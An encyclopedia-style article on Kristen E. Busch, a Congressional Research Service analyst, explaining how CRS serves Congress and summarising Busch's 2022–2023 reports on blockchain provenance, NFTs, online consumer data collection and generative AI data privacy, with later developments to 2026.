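# Kristen E. Busch: Congressional Research Service analyst in science and technology policy, 2022–2024

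## Who Kristen E. Busch is and what a CRS analyst does

Kristen E. Busch was an Analyst in Science and Technology Policy at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of the United States Congress. The reports that carry Busch's name date from April 2022 to spring 2024 and cover blockchain (a way of keeping tamper-resistant records, generally without a central authority), the collection of personal data online, generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, video or sound from patterns learned from existing data) and the video app TikTok. Busch has since left CRS, and a February 2025 CRS report refers to them as a former analyst.

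Searches found no official biography of Busch from CRS, a later employer or a conference, so Busch's education, earlier jobs and exact dates at the agency remain unknown. The dates on the reports show only roughly when Busch worked there, since an analyst can work for months before a first report comes out. The available sources are Busch's signed work and the contact lists in a CRS survey of science and technology issues, which show the subjects on which congressional offices could call Busch. Both are easy to misread without knowing how CRS operates.

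### What CRS does for Congress

CRS is a department of the Library of Congress. It began there in 1914 as the Legislative Reference Service, set up to answer reference questions, according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a 2026 issue of First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress. In 1970 Congress renamed it the Congressional Research Service and expanded its job to include analysing policy and legislation.

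The U.S. Code requires CRS, when a committee asks, to help it decide whether a bill is advisable, estimate the bill's probable results and evaluate alternatives. CRS must also prepare studies and reports for members and committees, on request or "upon its own initiative in anticipation of requests". It must do all this "without partisan bias", and the Librarian of Congress must appoint its staff without regard to political affiliation.

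CRS analysts' work reaches Congress in two ways. An office or committee can ask CRS a question and get a private answer by phone, email, briefing or confidential memorandum. CRS can also write a report for all of Congress on a subject that it expects to come up or that many offices are already asking about. The Congressional Research Service's *About Site & FAQs* describes the reports as both "anticipatory and on-demand". Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a given report anticipated questions or responded to them. CRS protects the identity of lawmakers who ask for research, and Government Executive's *Leaked CRS Memo Rekindles Debate on Protecting Lawmaker Confidentiality* (2015) covered an internal policy statement that treated this confidentiality as a "fundamental core value". The reasoning was that members should be able to explore a controversial idea without giving opponents something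 to use against them.

CRS responds to Congress privately far more often than it publishes reports. In the Congressional Research Service's *Majority Questions for the Record* (2023), Mary Mazanec, then the director of CRS, told a House subcommittee in May 2023 that staff held 475 in-person briefings and more than 57,000 consultations by phone and email in fiscal year 2022. For fiscal year 2024, First Branch Forecast cites 75,000 custom responses and 2,500 confidential memoranda, compared with about 1,000 new reports and 1,700 updates of old ones. These totals cover the whole agency and include no separate count for Busch, but they make it likely that a good part of any analyst's working week goes to work the public never sees.

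The written products come in several formats:

- A CRS Report is the full-length study, anywhere from several pages to more than a hundred.
- An In Focus is a two-page briefing.
- An Insight is a short note on a current event.

CRS launched the two shorter formats in 2014 because congressional offices had asked for material they could read more quickly. It also produces Legal Sidebars (short pieces on legal questions), podcasts and videos.

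Authors can revise a CRS Report after publication under the same number. The Library's website marks each report as new, updated or archived. "Archived" means that the content was current on its date and has not been updated since. The version date is therefore important when reading Busch's reports on fast-moving subjects.

When several people write a report together, one of them coordinates the work. The February 2024 edition of the survey with the contact lists is an extreme case: it lists sixty authors, with Jason Gallo, a research manager, as coordinator. Readers can tell from such a list who contributed, but not who wrote which sentences.

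### How the reports became public

For decades, Congress was the only direct recipient of CRS reports. Daniel Mulhollan, an earlier director, defended the practice in an internal memorandum that the Federation of American Scientists reported on. He feared that publication would put CRS between members and their constituents. Courts had regarded CRS as "adjunct staff" of Congress, and there was also concern that if it began to address the public directly, it might lose the protection of the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which shields legislative work from lawsuits.

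Many reports became public anyway. Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst, estimated in the R Street Institute's *Should Congressional Research Service reports be public?* that Steven Aftergood of the Federation might have 75 percent of them. Kosar objected that this was unfair because almost no ordinary reader knew where to look.

In March 2018, Congress required the Librarian of Congress to post every new or updated CRS report on a free public website. The provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Equal access to Congressional Research Service Reports*, excludes confidential work that CRS does for a particular request, so the memoranda stay private. It also allows the CRS director to remove employees' names and contact details from the public copies. For Busch, the author list in the February 2024 survey gives only a name and job title.

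All of Busch's known reports date from after this change. Ten years earlier, an analyst in the same post would officially have written only for Congress, and a reference like this one would have had to rely on leaked copies of the reports.

### What an analyst may say in public

Although CRS reports are public, the law allows CRS analysts to assist only members of Congress, committees and congressional staff. CRS directs journalists to an office address instead of to a report's author, and readers had no official way to ask Busch about her reports. Secrecy News' *CRS Director Moves to Restrict Analysts' Media Contacts* (2007) described a policy requiring staff to report any on-the-record contact with the press to a supervisor within 24 hours. It is unclear whether that exact rule still applied in 2022.

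Congressional Research Service management accepted in *Outside Speaking and Writing* (2004), a policy the agency last reviewed in 2008, that employees hold their own views on public questions. It asked them to attach a disclaimer to anything they wrote or said outside work, and to take the greatest care with the subjects they covered at CRS. Management feared that an analyst with a reputation for taking sides would make the agency "suspect" to members who disagreed. The agency's tone was a little warmer by 2023, when Mazanec told the House subcommittee that CRS encouraged staff to publish in a personal capacity, provided they had no conflict of interest and did not draw on confidential work.

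The main convention of CRS reports is to lay out options and leave the choice to Congress. The Library of Congress says staff "present the impact of proposed policy alternatives". The blockchain passage in the survey, for which Busch was the only contact, is typical. Its last paragraph lists options Congress "may wish to consider", including legislation to regulate particular uses of blockchain, such as digital assets, or oversight to influence how the technology develops. It doesn't indicate which would be better, or whether doing nothing would be better than either. It would therefore be wrong to cite the passage as Busch proposing regulation of digital assets.

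People have long disagreed about how far this restraint should go. CRS's statutory duties include helping committees judge whether a bill is advisable, which is hard to do without reaching conclusions. Fisher (2019), a constitutional specialist who worked at the agency from 1970 to 2006, argued in testimony to Congress that a standard of "neutrality" introduced in 2004 greatly limited professional analysis. In a similar complaint, a staff memorandum that appears in the R Street Institute's *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service* described CRS as working as "a neutral compiler of facts and opinions" on some politically sensitive topics. The president of the staff union testified in 2019 that internal reviewers had told some analysts to report only what others had said, and that authors had begun to scale back ambitious work on their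 own.

As First Branch Forecast recounts, CRS fired Morris Davis in 2009 after he criticised the Obama administration's detainee policy in the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2012 it withdrew a report on tax policy by the analyst Thomas Hungerford when some members of Congress disliked the conclusions, then reissued it with some of the language softened but the conclusions unchanged. A December 2009 letter, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*, explains the agency's position that, because its sole mission was to provide Congress with objective, nonpartisan research, staff had to avoid conduct that would undermine even the appearance of objectivity.

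Most of these critics are former employees or union officers with grievances against management, and nothing connects Busch to any of the disputes. The disputes also predate Busch's first known report, although the union was still complaining in 2023 of low morale and high attrition, and Mazanec left the directorship that year, partway through the period of Busch's signed work. They matter here because every CRS report passes through layers of internal review before release. Where a report by Busch stops short of a judgement, the caution may be the author's, a reviewer's or the house style, and readers can't tell which from the text. The reports are good evidence of what Busch studied and how CRS explained it to Congress, but almost no evidence of what Busch personally thought about TikTok or privacy law.

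### The subjects Busch covered

The best guide to Busch's portfolio is *Science and Technology Issues for the 118th Congress* (report number R47373), a survey that CRS revised repeatedly. That Congress sat from January 2023 to January 2025. Each topic gets about a page and ends with a "For Further Information" list of staff to contact and CRS products to read. According to Mazanec's answers to the House, managers assign topics partly according to congressional interest, and when someone leaves, they move the coverage to a colleague with overlapping expertise. A list therefore shows who was responsible for a subject on a given date.

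Busch appears in the information technology chapter of three editions of *Science and Technology Issues for the 118th Congress*: April 2023 (Gottron and Gallo, 2023), November 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2023), and February 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

| Topic | April 2023 | November 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | Sole contact | Sole contact | Sole contact |
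| Social media platforms | One of five contacts | One of seven | One of five |
| Big Tech and online platforms | One of five contacts | One of five | One of four |
| Artificial intelligence | Not listed | With Laurie Harris | With Laurie Harris |
| Consumer data privacy | No separate topic | No separate topic | With Chris Linebaugh and Clare Cho |
| Children on the internet | No separate topic | No separate topic | With Clare Cho and Peter Benson |

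On a quick count, Busch's topics doubled from three to six in ten months, partly because the layout changed. In the two 2023 editions, consumer data and protections for minors were part of the Big Tech topic, where Busch was already a contact. By February 2024, CRS had given each its own heading.

The main addition is artificial intelligence. In April 2023, Laurie Harris, another Analyst in Science and Technology Policy, was the only contact listed for congressional offices, and the reading list had one item, on deep fakes. By November, Busch was also listed as a contact, and the reading list had grown to eight items, including a primer on generative AI and data privacy that she had written in the meantime. The description of AI barely changed, and it kept the remark that the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022 "may represent a sentinel event" in popular use of AI.

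The lists also show the limits of Busch's responsibilities. Busch covered blockchain as a technology, but in the 2023 editions Paul Tierno handled cryptocurrency and Eva Su handled securities regulation of digital assets. Both were analysts in financial economics. CRS divided AI in the same way in the February 2024 edition. Legislative attorneys Christopher Zirpoli and Kevin Hickey handled copyright and patents, and Cheryl Cooper handled AI in finance. On shared topics, Busch was usually listed with lawyers and with Cho, an Analyst in Industrial Organization and Business, who was a contact for four of Busch's six topics in that edition.

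A contact is not necessarily an author, and most entries in the reading lists have no byline. The February 2024 edition does credit Busch for one entry, an In Focus on dark patterns, which are website and app designs that steer people into choices they did not intend to make.

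## First reports: blockchain, digital tokens and consumer data, 2022

Busch wrote three full-length CRS Reports in 2022. The first two, on blockchain in April and digital tokens in July, were written alone. The third, written with Clare Cho in October, covers the data that websites and apps collect about their users. The first two deal with records that are very hard to erase, which seems less desirable when the records are about people.

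### Blockchain and provenance

*Blockchain: Novel Provenance Applications* (Busch, 2022), CRS report R47064, covers the use of blockchain for provenance, the ability to know where an item came from and what has happened to it since. Its examples are supply chains, identity documents and property registers. It also discusses, for Congress, what role, if any, the federal government should play in developing or regulating such uses. Most of CRS's earlier work on blockchain concerned money. The report lists nineteen earlier CRS products on financial uses and only three on non-financial ones. The copy on the Federation of American Scientists' website is dated 8 April 2022, and a second version is dated 12 April.

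The computers on a blockchain network, called nodes, group transactions into blocks. Software runs each block through a hash function, which turns the data into a string of characters from which nobody can recover the original. The next block stores that string. If someone later edits a delivery record in block 1, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in block 2. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute block 2, which breaks the match with block 3, and so on to the end of the chain.

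Forgery is also difficult because many nodes hold the whole ledger and check each update against one another's copies. On a public network such as Bitcoin's, a forger would need about 51 percent of the computing power that generates blocks, because the false chain has to grow faster than the real one.

Busch calls such records "immutable" but gives two examples that show their permanence depends on the people running the network. Seven mining pools, groups that combine their computers to add blocks, held nearly 80 percent of Bitcoin's computing power. After a $50 million hack, most participants in the Ethereum network agreed to change its software and move the stolen funds back.

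Walmart's food tracing is an example of how a company might use a blockchain. In 2018 IBM launched Food Trust, a blockchain that only authorised participants can read or add to. A supplier uploads data about a batch of food, authorised nodes check that the entry follows the network's rules, and the entry goes into a block. Companies further along the supply chain add their own entries. If the food turns out to be contaminated, an investigator can follow the entries back from the shop to the source. Walmart tracked more than 500 items through the system. In 2020 it helped the Food and Drug Administration with six investigations and supplied detailed information on the original source within an hour, which had previously taken up to seven days.

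That is a large gain over Walmart's older process, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the blockchain from that of putting everyone's data in one digital place, which an ordinary shared database might also have done. Busch makes the related point that blockchain can add unnecessary complexity compared with conventional databases.

The nodes also cannot check the first entry against the food itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Blockchain Technology and Agriculture*, a briefing that Busch cites, explains why this is a bigger problem for farm produce than for cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency's records relate directly to the thing of value, but a record about lettuce only represents something that happened in a field or a warehouse, and someone has to enter it. If a grower enters conventional lettuce as organic, the hashes will show that nobody has changed the entry since,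 but not that it was false from the start.

Government blockchain projects had mixed results. Sweden's land registry cut the steps in a property sale from 34 to 13 in a pilot that required the buyer's bank and the registry to sign digitally. Cook County in Illinois tested a blockchain for land records but did not convert them on a large scale afterwards, and Delaware's project never launched because of concerns about cost.

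The main risks come from blockchain's permanence. An error in someone's record may persist despite efforts to correct it, and if a future attacker breaks the encryption, personal data on a public chain permanently loses its confidentiality. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased, which is difficult on a blockchain because it is designed to keep records permanently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, had explored an "editable blockchain" in response, but editing gives up some of the permanence that makes the technology useful for tracking provenance. Energy use is a separate problem. As of January 2022, Bitcoin used roughly as much energy per year as Argentina.

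Most of the policy options are mild. Congress could fund research on blockchain and its failures, have NIST work on standards that let separate networks exchange data, or direct agencies to write guidance for non-financial uses, as financial regulators had already done for cryptocurrency. It could also extend regulation to blockchain platforms and network operators. One proposal, which Busch attributes to outside academics, would require developers to register every blockchain application in a searchable database.

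### Digital tokens

The April report discusses non-fungible tokens (NFTs) in only a few sentences. *Non-Fungible Tokens (NFTs)* (Busch 2022), report R47189, dated 20 July 2022, is devoted to them. It describes NFTs as unique units of data on a blockchain that can signify ownership of something else, usually a digital image, a piece of music or a video. Each NFT has its own identifying data, so it is not interchangeable with another, as fungible tokens such as bitcoins are.

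To create or "mint" an NFT, most people upload a file to an online marketplace. The marketplace runs a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that acts automatically when certain conditions are met, to record the new token in the ledger. The entry includes an identifying number, a time, and the addresses of the sender's and receiver's digital wallets, the software or devices that hold users' cryptographic keys. The marketplace then sells the token at a fixed price or by auction, usually for cryptocurrency, and another ledger entry records the buyer's wallet as the new owner. Some marketplaces delay minting until the sale, so the buyer rather than the creator pays the minting fee.

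The picture usually stays off the blockchain because storing it there would be slow and expensive. The token only links to it. If the company hosting the picture shuts down, the link may stop working, though the buyer's ownership record remains permanently on the blockchain.

Even when the link to the work functions, the buyer of an NFT may own only the token. The ledger records the buyer as the token's owner and lets the buyer transfer it. The creator holds copyright from the moment the work is made, unless a contract or the terms of sale transfer it. Some sellers license the work for personal use, others allow commercial use, and some don't specify. An artist can also sell multiple NFTs of the same image.

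The seller may not own the work either. Many marketplaces did not ask for proof of legal ownership before minting, and in 2021 the art website DeviantArt found 25,000 NFTs sold without the artists' permission. The problem is the same as with the lettuce. A blockchain can show who minted a token and who has held it since, but it can't verify that the first seller had any right to the picture.

Busch puts the NFT market at between $17 billion and $40 billion in transactions in 2021, but the report's summary gives the upper figure as "over $44 billion", so these numbers are rough. Wash trading, in which someone trades an asset back and forth with themselves to make it look more valuable, may inflate them. One data company found more than $8 billion of wash trading on the marketplace LooksRare, whose trades at the time totalled about $9.5 billion.

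A study that Busch cites found that about three-quarters of NFTs sold for less than $15, although one work by the artist Beeple had sold for more than $69 million. NFT trading was declining when the report came out. By one count, it fell about 95 percent, from $1.07 billion a week in August 2021 to $52 million a week in mid-May 2022.

Buyers faced fraud as well as falling prices. In a "rug pull", a promoter talks up a project, takes investors' money and disappears. Congress first had to decide whether to treat NFTs as one class of technology or regulate particular uses. Classifying some as securities would subject them to the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but might also affect tokens that people want to use as proof of identity or event tickets. Without creating new classifications, Congress could direct the SEC or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which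 polices deceptive business practices, to act against misleading sales. It could also fund more enforcement or require sellers to disclose more.

In a letter of 9 June 2022, Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy had already asked the US Patent and Trademark Office and the US Copyright Office to study the ownership question jointly. *Senators Dive Into the World of NFTs*, a note by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, covers the request. The two offices' *Non-Fungible Tokens and Intellectual Property*, published in March 2024, found that a marketplace's unauthorised display of a work to sell an NFT may infringe copyright unless it qualifies as fair use. Its notes link to both of Busch's blockchain reports.

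*Non-Fungible Tokens (NFTs)* (2024), an April briefing paper from the National Archives and Records Administration, also cites Busch's July report on how tokens represent ownership and reproduces its diagram of an NFT sale. The paper examines whether agencies might have to keep NFTs as federal records and whether the tokens could help prove that other records are genuine. The archivists expected NFTs to have a limited effect, partly because of broken links. They also noted that Ethereum had begun switching to a method of validating transactions that needs much less energy, so Busch's 2022 passages on the environmental effects of NFTs are out of date.

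### Consumer data, with Clare Cho

CRS published report R47298 on 31 October 2022. The first version is titled *Online Consumer Data Collection*. A library record made from the CRS website that December lists the report under Cho and Busch as *Online consumer data collection and data privacy*, so CRS seems to have lengthened the title within two months.

Cho, who also worked on CRS's later TikTok report, covered industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete and why some markets have a few large firms while others have many small ones. An earlier CRS briefing, *How Consumer Data Affects Competition Through Digital Advertising* (2020), illustrates the field's approach to personal data. It looks beyond privacy to whether data collection affects competition among advertisers and among the sites that depend on advertising. Busch's field, science and technology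 policy, covers how a technology works and what government might do about it, and the October report required knowledge of both fields.

Cho and Busch distinguish data that a website or app collects about its own users from data that outside companies collect there. They describe five tools:

| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie | A website stores a small file on the visitor's device, often with an ID | Outside companies match their cookie IDs and merge what they know about a person |
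| Tracking pixel | An invisible image triggers code that sends the visitor's actions to another company | An investigation found Meta's pixel on 30% of the 100,000 most popular websites |
| Fingerprinting | Code combines details such as screen size and operating system into an identifier | A study found that 80–90% of desktop fingerprints were unique |
| Application programming interface (API) | Two programs exchange data through it | Cambridge Analytica took Facebook users' data through one without their knowledge |
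| Software development kit (SDK) | Developers build another company's ready-made code into an app | Zoom's iPhone app sent data to Meta even about people with no Facebook account |

Companies use the data to run and improve their services, personalise content, target advertising and inform machine-learning models. They also sell it, often through data brokers who combine records from many sources. Removing names gives limited protection. In one dataset of 1.5 million people, four approximate locations were enough to identify 95 percent of them.

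The United States had no single law covering personal data in general. It had separate laws for banks, health care and children under 13, which left gaps. For instance, a health app with no link to a doctor or insurer may fall outside the federal health privacy law. The FTC filled some of the gaps by treating broken privacy promises as deception. In 2021 it settled with Flo, a women's health app, over allegations that the app had disclosed millions of users' health information to other companies through SDKs.

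Any general law would affect competition as well as privacy. Banning collection would protect people most, but a navigation app could no longer warn of a traffic jam. An established app could still estimate journey times from its old data, which a new app would not have. A ban on selling or transferring data could also favour companies that already hold a lot of it. Requiring companies to be more open would interfere least with their business, but it might also have the least effect, since most people do not read privacy policies.

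Congress was considering the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee had approved in July 2022. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "major enforcement holes" in the bill, according to a Congressional Research Service Legal Sidebar. Cho and Busch set out five choices that Congress would face in this or any other privacy bill.

The first is breadth. A law could cover consumer data generally or add protection for sensitive kinds, such as fingerprints and other biometric data. But companies can often infer sensitive data from data that the law doesn't list as sensitive. Busch returned to the scope of privacy law in the 2023 primer on generative AI.

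Congress would also have to decide whether to put duties on operators, such as limits on what they collect or sell, or let consumers choose who receives their data. Under the second approach, the results would depend heavily on whether data stays private until consumers agree to share it or is shared unless they opt out. After Apple required iPhone apps to ask permission for tracking, one firm estimated that only 2 to 6 percent of daily US users allowed it in the first month.

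The third choice is preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws. Five states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by then. Operators, especially small ones, may find it costly to follow several sets of rules, but preemption could stop states from passing stricter laws.

The fourth is whether to include a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies themselves. Supporters argue that a single federal agency can't pursue every case of harm. Opponents expect frivolous lawsuits that small companies could not afford to fight. Some commentators proposed a compromise that would require a review before a case went ahead and tie damages to the seriousness of the harm.

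Preemption and the right to sue are matters of direct trade-offs between identifiable groups, not technical questions. Lawmakers were still working on a general privacy law in 2024, when the Congressional Research Service (2024) described a new draft, the American Privacy Rights Act, that borrowed from the 2022 bill.

The last topic is unintended effects, for which the evidence comes from Europe. One study estimated that the GDPR caused more than a third of the apps on Google's store to leave and cut the rate at which new ones appeared by 47.2 percent. Another found that most people who used the law to opt out of tracking already blocked cookies or browsed privately. The first estimate doesn't show how many people used the apps that left, or how many of those apps had depended on collecting data that their users would have preferred to keep private.

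## The 2023 primer on generative AI and data privacy

*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Data Privacy* (R47569) is a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report on what generative AI does with personal information. Busch wrote the eight-page report alone, and it is dated 23 May 2023, nearly seven months after the report on consumer data. Some members of Congress had become interested in the risks of generative AI after the release of ChatGPT and Google's Bard chatbot. Busch wrote for readers who might never have used either. The only figure shows a short poem about the Library of Congress, which CRS staff generated with ChatGPT, and a picture of the building in the style of Van Gogh.

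Busch starts from the premise that these privacy concerns were not new or unique to generative AI, but that the technology's scale and capacity might create new problems for Congress.

### How personal data gets into a model and out again

Most training data for generative AI comes from public web pages. Programs called crawlers work systematically through websites and copy what they find on each page. Someone then packages the results and sells or gives them to AI developers. Busch names two large text collections, Common Crawl and the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), and an image collection, LAION, which holds billions of pictures with descriptions.

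Many developers do not disclose exactly what they train on, so outsiders have to examine the datasets they know about. When the *Washington Post* and the Allen Institute for AI examined one of these, C4, in 2023, they found copyrighted material and state voter registration records. These records may be public, but few voters would expect a company to train a chatbot on them.

During training, a language model learns patterns from text and can also memorise parts of it. Busch cites academic and industry research which found that some models may reveal personal information from their training data, so a stranger's prompt could return someone's name or phone number. The primer doesn't estimate how often this happens.

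People also provide data when they use a finished system. Someone might describe an illness to a health care chatbot without realising that the company could store the conversation and use it to retrain the model. Many chatbots' terms of service allowed companies to reuse what people typed. Khan Academy, Duolingo and Snapchat had already added ChatGPT to their services, and people whose data helped train it might not know that their data was supporting commercial products.

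In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from using Italian users' data. OpenAI restored its service in Italy after agreeing to changes, such as letting users request the removal of personal data under the GDPR.

### The figures for GPT-3

Busch illustrates the amount of training data with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020. It was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which is about 225 billion words at about three-quarters of a word per token. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output.

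A third figure is wrong. Busch writes that the model behind ChatGPT was trained, in part, on more than 45 terabytes of text from the internet, citing *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020). But Brown and colleagues give 45 terabytes as the size of the compressed Common Crawl text before filtering. Filtering reduced it to 570 gigabytes, about one-eightieth as much. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of the C4 dataset, gives the same two figures for GPT-3.

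The filter kept pages that resembled collections of high-quality text, and the researchers removed near-duplicate documents. They then added books, English Wikipedia and a set of pages gathered by following web links. Training passed through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text, so the 225 billion words include some repetition.

Both sizes are relevant to privacy. OpenAI downloaded 45 terabytes of text, of which 570 gigabytes were available for training. The smaller set is not necessarily safer, because Brown and colleagues describe filtering for quality and duplication, and a well-written page about someone's divorce could pass both filters.

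The figures also describe an older model than the one most people were using. Laurie Harris noted in a Congressional Research Service overview, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (9 June 2023), that ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 or, for paying subscribers, GPT-4.

### Five areas for Congress

The rest of the primer sets out what Congress could do in five areas: existing laws, proposed privacy bills, the powers of federal agencies, scraping, and research.

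The United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law, and its existing federal privacy laws applied to generative AI only in some circumstances. A company that put a chatbot in a children's video game, for example, might have to follow the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Some state laws let people find out what a business collects about them, delete it or opt out of its sale. But some of these laws exempt public data, which could include much of what generative models train on.

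People with complaints about AI had therefore turned to other kinds of law, including copyright, defamation and the right of publicity, which protects against unauthorised commercial use of a person's likeness. Congress could pass a comprehensive privacy law with specific provisions for generative AI. Busch mentions the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, as one model lawmakers could examine.

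The privacy bills already before Congress commonly included notice and consent, opt-outs, and data deletion or retention limits. These could all apply to AI developers, but they would help some people much more than others.

Federal agencies could also act under laws already in force. FTC chair Lina Khan had said that existing laws contained no exemption for AI. She also worried about competition, since machine learning depends on huge amounts of data and storage that large companies are more likely to have. Congress could update the agencies' powers, or consider what resources they would need for more oversight.

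No federal law banned scraping public web data. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes people liable for getting information from a computer without authorisation, but some courts had held that this did not cover public websites. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had scraped more than 20 billion images, including social media profile photos, for software and databases that it supplied to police and others. Busch points out that researchers, journalists and civil society groups also scrape websites for work that may be in the public interest, and a broad limit on scraping could stop them too.

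The last option is to fund research on privacy-enhancing technologies. These include federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stays on separate devices, and synthetic data, meaning artificial records that resemble real ones. Smaller models could reduce some privacy risks by using less data or keeping it out of the cloud. But a smaller dataset may represent the population less well and make bias worse.

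### An old web page as a test

Suppose someone put up a personal web page in 2017 with their name, phone number and an account of an illness, then took it down in 2020. GPT-3's Common Crawl text came from monthly collections made between 2016 and 2019, so it could include a copy of that page.

A notice requirement would do little for this person. A chatbot company can show a notice to its own users when they sign up, but it has no contact with the page's author and may never have visited the original site. The author would probably never read a notice on the company's website. Requiring consent before collection would protect the author much more, because the developer would have to leave the page out unless the author agreed. But applying that rule to the whole web would come close to banning scraping for AI training. Busch doesn't discuss such a case, but notes that some scholars doubt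 whether notice and consent are effective at all.

An opt-out has a similar problem, because the author would have to find out which developers had the page and contact each of them, preferably before training started. Busch acknowledges that an opt-out may be cumbersome and may not protect data scraped from the public web.

Busch describes a possible requirement for companies to let users delete their data from existing datasets, and notes that most leading chatbots did not then let users delete personal information. Deletion looks more promising because the author knows exactly what they want removed, but deleting the page from a dataset does not undo training that has already happened. The page may have influenced the model's parameters, and Busch does not address whether a right to deletion would cover the trained model. A maximum retention period would help only if it expired before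 training.

Busch adds that people may find any of these rights hard to exercise and that companies may find it hard to comply. The rights all suit someone who types about an illness into a chatbot better than they suit the person who wrote the old page, because the chatbot company can usually attach a choice or a deletion request to the user's account. Rules on scraping would probably matter more to the person who wrote the page, but they could also hinder journalists and researchers.

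### Risks outside the primer

Busch names misinformation, copyright and non-consensual sexual imagery as other potential harms of generative AI, but limits the primer to privacy. On copyright, Busch refers readers to a Legal Sidebar by Christopher Zirpoli. Busch does not discuss alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or the possibility that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe.

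The primer leaves out catastrophic risk, which is unsurprising in eight pages on data privacy. Harris's June overview was broader and covered bias, jobs and independent testing of models, but it didn't cover catastrophic risk either.

### Reception, a video and a change of authors

Harris's CRS overview referred readers to the primer for more on data privacy. The librarian Gary Price linked to both in *New Congressional Research Service (CRS) Report* (2023), a post on a library news site. The Living Library's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Data Privacy* reproduced the primer's opening for readers interested in governance.

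The trade press made the primer sound more like advice. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported as its "bottom-line takeaway" that Congress should use the state of privacy law as a guidepost in regulating AI. In a later MeriTalk article, Cate Burgan wrote that CRS had "called on lawmakers" to do so. Busch wrote only that Congress "may consider" such legislation. The first MeriTalk article also repeated the 45-terabyte figure without correcting it.

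CRS made a video on the same subject, *Science and Technology Q&A: Generative AI and Data Privacy* (WVB00554). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a February list of the agency's AI products, includes the video but names no presenters. Later editions name the people in other videos but omit this one. Busch is an obvious candidate, given the title, but searches found nothing to confirm that she presented it.

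The Congressional Research Service (CRS) now credits the primer, R47569, to Ling Zhu and Laurie Harris. Their names appear in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a new version of the CRS product list dated 14 April, and remain in the 20 November 2026 update. The 2023 text names only Busch, so citations of that version should credit Busch. CRS may have revised the primer or simply reassigned it after Busch left, but the lists don't include a reason for the change.

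### What has changed since 2023

The primer stated that the United States has no comprehensive privacy law, which was still true at the federal level in late 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (August 2026), by Dominique Greene-Sanders, counts at least 19 states with comprehensive laws, up from five in October 2022.

The main federal proposal in 2026 was the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill that a House subcommittee discussed on 3 June. Its supporters counted 22 state privacy laws and wanted one national standard, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Critics feared it would weaken the stronger state laws. Judging by the headline of Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), consent also came up. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reported that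 opponents also thought the bill too favourable to companies.

By September, experts thought a federal privacy law was highly unlikely in 2026, partly because of the midterm elections (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). The House did pass a narrower bill on privacy and safety for children and teenagers, but key senators opposed it, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*.

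The EU's AI Act is now law. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are interacting with AI, as Greene-Sanders notes. This may help users decide what to type, but it doesn't help the author of a scraped page, who may never use the chatbot.

Some of the primer's concerns reappear in *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress. The GAO brought together 12 experts, who identified ten privacy risks from AI. One is that personal data may remain in an AI system and be difficult to remove, the same difficulty that limits a right to deletion. Another is the use of data for a purpose other than the original one, such as training a model on health records collected for patient care.

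The experts went further than Busch, saying that an AI system can combine datasets that seem anonymous to identify the people in them or infer facts about those people that appear in none of the original records. Deleting one web page would not prevent that if similar details remained elsewhere.

The audit also makes the primer's research option look less certain. Privacy-enhancing technologies can help, but they have limits. Differential privacy limits how much a result can reveal about any one person, but stronger protection makes the data less useful. Encryption doesn't stop a system from inferring sensitive facts. An October 2023 executive order required the National Science Foundation to fund a network for research on such technologies, but the order has since been rescinded. GAO also compared federal AI guidance with ten privacy challenges and found that it fully addressed two and partly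 addressed eight.

Chatbot conversations are a larger concern than they were in 2023. About half of US adults report using AI chatbots, according to a 2026 survey that Greene-Sanders cites, and one in ten use them for emotional support or advice. In 2025, more than 300,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok leaked, some containing names and passwords. Busch had concentrated on a different risk, that companies would reuse what people typed.

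In September 2025, the FTC asked seven companies how they evaluated companion chatbots and complied with privacy requirements. Utah now prohibits suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information or messages, which addresses part of the problem in Busch's health care example. Some companies explain how users can delete their data, so the primer's remark about deletion needs checking against each service's current policy.

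The federal options have changed much less. Greene-Sanders lists consent, disclosure of how companies use data for training, retention periods, and the ability to opt out or delete data, all of which Busch had covered in some form three years earlier. The August report refers readers to Harris's overview rather than the primer for more on how generative AI collects and uses data. Harris had dropped her own reference to Busch's work by the April 2025 version of the overview, the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

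## TikTok, shared authorship and departure from CRS, 2023–2024

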